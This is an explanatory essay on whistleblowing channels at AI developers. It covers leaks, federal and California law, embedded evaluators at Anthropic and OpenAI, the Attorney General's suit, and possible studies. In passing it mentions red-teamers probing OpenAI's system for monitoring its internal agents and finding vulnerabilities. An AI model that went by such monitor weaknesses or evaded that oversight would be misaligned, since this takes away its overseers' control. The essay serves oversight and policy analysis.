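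Even if a jury acquits him, OpenAI had good reason to restrict access after finding a hidden recorder where its executives met. It already had other reasons to do so. The Indian Express reports that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some of the staff who complained about lax security concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. In August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work.

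According to these employees, competition at first left information easy to access inside OpenAI, because the company was racing to release products, and later gave it a reason to restrict access, because the information had become more valuable. Other developers have similar reasons to do so. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

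AI tools make open access riskier. A thief once could not easily find the important parts of a large, disorganised collection of documents, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A safety researcher could use the same tool to learn that another team had skipped a test. Limiting what the tool can find would stop both searches.

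Restricting access to test logs could greatly reduce whistleblowing. Suppose 200 employees can read a log and each has a 1% chance of noticing a problem and raising it. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If the company cuts access to 20 people, that chance falls to about 18%. The drop would be smaller if the remaining 20 were the people most likely to understand the log, such as the safety team, and larger if they had all approved the test themselves. The company could also question 20 people much more thoroughly than 200 if someone leaked the log or quoted it in an anonymous report.

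SB 53's first years coincide with a security campaign at the company with most of the known cases, so a fall in leaks in 2026 or 2027 would not by itself show that the law works. A fall in leaks together with a rise in internal reports would be better evidence.

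## What would make a channel a real alternative to leaking?

An insider who goes to a reporter can expect the public to find out, and may hope that publicity will force someone to act. An insider who uses an official channel often has no assurance of either. Most proposals for better channels are meant to provide publicity or action, or to make it safer for insiders to use them.

### Reporting a danger before anyone breaks a law

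The most detailed proposals come from Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They support the federal bill, S. 1792, but would remove one condition. The bill protects an employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law only if her company has failed to respond to it "appropriately". She would have to prove both the danger and the failure, and the company could cite any response, however superficial, in its defence. They would keep the "substantial and specific danger" test, which has protected federal employees for decades, and they say courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

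A wider scope could encourage false or self-interested reports. An employee who expects to lose her job might report a weak concern to make dismissal harder. Another proposal would add to that temptation by having courts presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation. But the company could rebut the presumption with records of poor performance from before the report, and the bill would not protect a report that the employee had no reasonable grounds to believe.

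Some evidence suggests that groundless reports would not swamp the system. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* says that the EU's broader rules have not produced an overwhelming number of reports, though the Initiative campaigns for such rules. The American study of unemployment benefits is stronger evidence, because confirmed violations rose along with complaints when reporting became less risky.

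### Talking to independent evaluators

Gitau and colleagues would also protect anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement, including an evaluator's researcher who finds that a company has published only its favourable test results. Congress set a precedent in 2013 when it extended whistleblower protection to the employees of federal contractors, and the Supreme Court set another in 2014 when it ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers the employees of a listed company's contractors.

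This would protect an evaluator who reports to officials. To protect an engineer who reports a concern to an evaluator, Congress would also have to add evaluators to the list of approved recipients.

Companies could object that each evaluator would hold several rivals' secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Congress could protect only employees' reports to evaluators who already have access to the company and are bound by confidentiality. That would keep secrets safer, but the company would choose who could hear its employees' concerns.

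### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

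Anthropic announced its first arrangement with this level of access on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR's staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's agreements followed in November.

| Evaluator | Access | Contact with staff | What it may publish |
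|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; most internal systems | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Its findings, without a company veto but with narrow redactions that it may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review of chemical and biological risks | Not announced | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Approved staff; others only after Apollo tells OpenAI | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information |
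| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models | Approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Not announced in detail |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models, to help debug training | Works with OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Some of what it learns |

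UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the researchers. This encouragement is only company policy, but it may be the most useful term for a worried employee because it lets her speak to an outside expert without first working out whether she has permission.

OpenAI's terms are much less useful to her. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She therefore can't use Apollo as a confidential channel. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established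 standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce will publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused, and its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It is taking no payment from OpenAI. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

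Gyges, writing before either company had announced its terms, argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacked independence, staff and authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Its record on competence is better than Gyges implies. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator can publish a warning but can't compel a company to produce documents or delay a launch, and the company can decline to renew its access.

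### Officials with the skill and power to act

A public authority can have legal powers that evaluators lack, but it may not have their knowledge. Before SB 53 became law, the AI Whistleblower Initiative reported that, in early survey results, very few AI company insiders trusted government to handle a complex report quickly and knowledgeably. The Initiative gave no figures, and insiders chose whether to take part. It proposes that the bodies receiving reports hire technical staff, or at least have the money and the right to consult independent experts at short notice.

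California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has shown he is willing to act. By the end of September 2026 he had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without proper safeguards. The suit asks a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI says that it has cooperated with the state and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

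The suit relies on the general law of public nuisance and unfair competition. LawAI had doubted that the Attorney General had a clear mandate over dangers that break no AI law. That doubt will be weaker if a court accepts these claims. An employee deciding whether to report may also think the Attorney General is more likely to act.

But the case also shows how little a subpoena may produce. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Bonta's office says that there were at least 80 incidents and that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, an insider could help the state a great deal just by telling it which logs exist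 and what to ask for.

The Office of Emergency Services is in a weaker position because it specialises in disaster response and has no express power to investigate the basis for a company's risk summary. The EU's AI Office has enforcement powers and can question anonymous reporters, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative thinks European regulators have even less AI expertise than American ones. All three offices could help insiders judge their capacity by publishing how many technical specialists read reports and how long replies usually take.

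Overload is a serious risk for a small team. Suppose an agency has four specialists who can each assess two reports a month, or 96 a year between them. If a wider law raised the number of reports from 60 to 200 a year, the backlog would grow by 104 a year. The agency could assess the most dangerous cases first, but the people left waiting would have more reason to leak.

Officials may also have reasons not to act on a report. A federal government that wants to lead in AI, or that relies on a developer's models for defence, may not welcome evidence that would delay those models. California has a financial interest in the companies it oversees because it taxes them. The best protection is to let employees choose among recipients who don't answer to one another. S. 1792 would do this by including every member of Congress. Each additional recipient increases the risk that a secret gets out, so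 a first report could describe the evidence without attaching all of it.

### An answer by a deadline

The AI Whistleblower Initiative argues that people who report out of moral duty care about what happens after they report, and that hearing nothing back may drive them to go public. It points to the EU Directive, which requires recipients to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. SB 53 requires monthly updates on reports made through companies' internal channels, and a similar rule could apply to officials who receive reports.

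If the agency has a deadline to reply, an employee who hears nothing has more reason to think it isn't working on her report. Suppose she starts out thinking there is an even chance that it is. Without a deadline, the agency has a 40% chance of sending news within three months if it is working on the report and a 30% chance if it isn't. After three months of silence, she would still put the chance that it is working on the report at 46%. If a deadline raises the first figure to 90% and leaves the second at 30%, a reply would raise her estimate to 75%, but silence would cut it to about 13%. The deadline therefore discourages leaks when agencies meet it, but missed deadlines may encourage them.

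An agency that has done nothing could also meet the deadline by sending her an uninformative form letter. To prevent this, the rule could require the agency to describe what it has done or explain why it has taken no action. The agency could still withhold details that might compromise an investigation.

### Going public when officials do nothing

Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosures under much the same conditions as the EU Directive, such as when an earlier report has brought no adequate action or the danger is imminent. Their proposal excludes classified information. They accept that it has no precedent in American law, but argue that without it an employee has to stay in a channel that isn't working or lose all her protection.

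The main risk of a public disclosure is that it can't be undone. An employee might wrongly decide that a danger was imminent and publish a method for getting a model to help design a weapon. The exclusion for classified information would not stop her, because most company secrets are not classified. Lawmakers could add Australia's condition that a disclosure reveal no more than necessary. She could then say that the model failed a safety test and that managers launched it anyway, but not publish the instructions that defeated its safeguards. A journalist would find her claim harder to verify without those instructions, although an evaluator with access to the model could confirm it.

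Of these proposals, this one comes closest to meeting the needs of insiders who want the public to know. It would also give officials a reason to respond on time, because the employee would be free to speak if they failed to act.

### Paying people who report

Gitau and colleagues are more concerned with what an employee could lose than with rewards. They cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether a whistleblower can recover equity that had not yet vested when she lost her job. Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that would add equity to the double back pay S. 1792 already offers. They also suggest that early vesting would work as an incentive, much like the SEC's rewards.

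Large payments might attract people who care more about money than safety, or tempt them to wait while a violation grows. The SEC limits the first problem by paying only when information leads to a successful case. But a similar programme under SB 53, paying the SEC's rates of 10% to 30%, would offer only $100,000 to $300,000 from the maximum $1 million penalty, less than the median engineer earns in a year. Protecting equity would probably bring in more reports, and it would not make leaking safer because it would apply only to protected reports.

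### Publishing what officials learn in confidence

The public could still learn something from confidential reports if an independent reader summarised them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which evaluators read information that the company won't publish and share their evidence and conclusions. METR has done this for parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

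California could use the same method for the risk summaries it receives. A qualified reader would see the full documents and publish a short account of the risks, the safeguards and any disagreement with the company. The account could also state whether the company had redacted anything important to its conclusions, so the public would know whether secrecy had affected them without seeing the confidential material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, stated that the companies had made no such redactions except where noted.

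A published summary could still reveal an unreleased model to competitors. Transluce's contract prevents this, so OpenAI evidently takes the concern seriously. The state could delay publication until the company released the model or, say, six months had passed, whichever came first. The deadline would stop a company from keeping the model's risks secret indefinitely by never releasing it, but six months may be far too long for an employee who thinks the danger is immediate.

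### Stopping the channel from exposing its users

Reporting a concern internally can make an employee easier to identify if they later leak. An Astral Codex Ten blog post advising worried AI staff warns that complaining internally and then blowing the whistle is a classic mistake, because companies easily connect the two. It adds that some companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document. Employees who follow this advice will skip the internal channel, even if it might have solved the problem.

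Gitau and colleagues would make it illegal to impede or discourage a protected report, as the SEC's rule on confidentiality agreements does. Lawmakers could go further and ban companies from searching for the author of an anonymous report. A company would object that it needs to investigate theft, and the recorder found at OpenAI illustrates why. It could keep that power if an outside investigator handled any case where the suspected leaker might also have made a protected report, and told the company only what it needed to know about the leak.

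Outside advice can also help employees before they report anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An employee might learn that her concern is mistaken, or that it is serious enough to justify the risk of reporting it.

### Acting as a group

Astral Codex Ten argues that AI staff could organise instead of reporting alone. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, which it calls "concerted activity". According to the blog, two employees are enough, even without a recognised union, and the company could not fire them for discussing demands or striking over workplace conditions. Their demands could include safety staffing, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. The blog suggests starting with the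 automation of AI research, since it threatens researchers' own jobs.

A group of employees is harder to ignore than one, and it can make demands without anyone revealing a secret. Acting together also partly solves the problem of colleagues each waiting for someone else to speak first. But the law protects strikes about harm to the public much less than strikes about working conditions. It also doesn't protect supervisors, who may include some of the most influential researchers. Companies can hire replacements for strikers, though according to the blog, top researchers are too scarce for this to be a practical threat.

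The blog also describes a scenario in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic jointly refuse to build models whose reasoning is hard to monitor. That would address the fear that a rival will go ahead anyway, but some versions might be illegal, according to the blog. Companies could also fairly suspect that staff were using safety as a pretext to protect their own jobs. Organising would be most useful in disputes like Balesni's, where staff want to change a lawful decision and have nothing to report to an authority. It would not help someone who has discovered a hidden incident and can't tell colleagues about it.

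### A study that could test the idea

To find out whether better channels replace leaks, researchers would need records that companies and agencies now have little reason to combine.

| Subject | Who could keep the record | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Companies, agencies and evaluators | Date, subject, recipient, and whether the person had already tried another route |
| Responses | The same bodies | Days until the first reply, what the recipient did, and whether it fixed the problem |
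| Retaliation | An independent research group | Pay, promotion and job losses over two years, for people who reported and for similar colleagues |
| Press leaks | The same research group | Each confidential fact published, its date, and whether the company had a duty to publish it |

The research group would match leaks to earlier reports on the same subject without giving employers or officials any names.

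New York, unlike California, already protects staff in any job who report some dangers that break no law. If Congress passed S. 1792, it would therefore change more for most staff in California than for their colleagues in New York. The most promising study would compare these two groups at the same companies before and after the bill passed. Berger and Lee used a similar method to study state reward laws.

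Press leaks are too rare, and their sources too well hidden, for researchers to compare offices. Researchers could instead use an anonymous survey to describe a specific danger that breaks no law and ask staff whom they would tell first. Suppose 20% of staff in both California and New York would choose a reporter, and the new law cut this to 10% in California but had no effect in New York. Researchers would need about 450 answers from each state before the law and another 450 from each afterward for an 80% chance of detecting the change. To detect a fall from 10% to 5%, they would need about 1,000 from each state each time. The developers' New York offices may be too small for this, so the study would probably have to include other AI companies. People may not do what they say they would, so researchers should also check the answers against records of actual reports.

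A single company could run a smaller test without waiting for Congress. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI could let its teams speak to evaluators without prior approval, adding a few teams each month in random order. Teams still waiting would serve as a comparison group. The evaluators would count how many employees approached them and how many of the concerns were new to managers. A confidential survey would record whether staff had considered going to the press.
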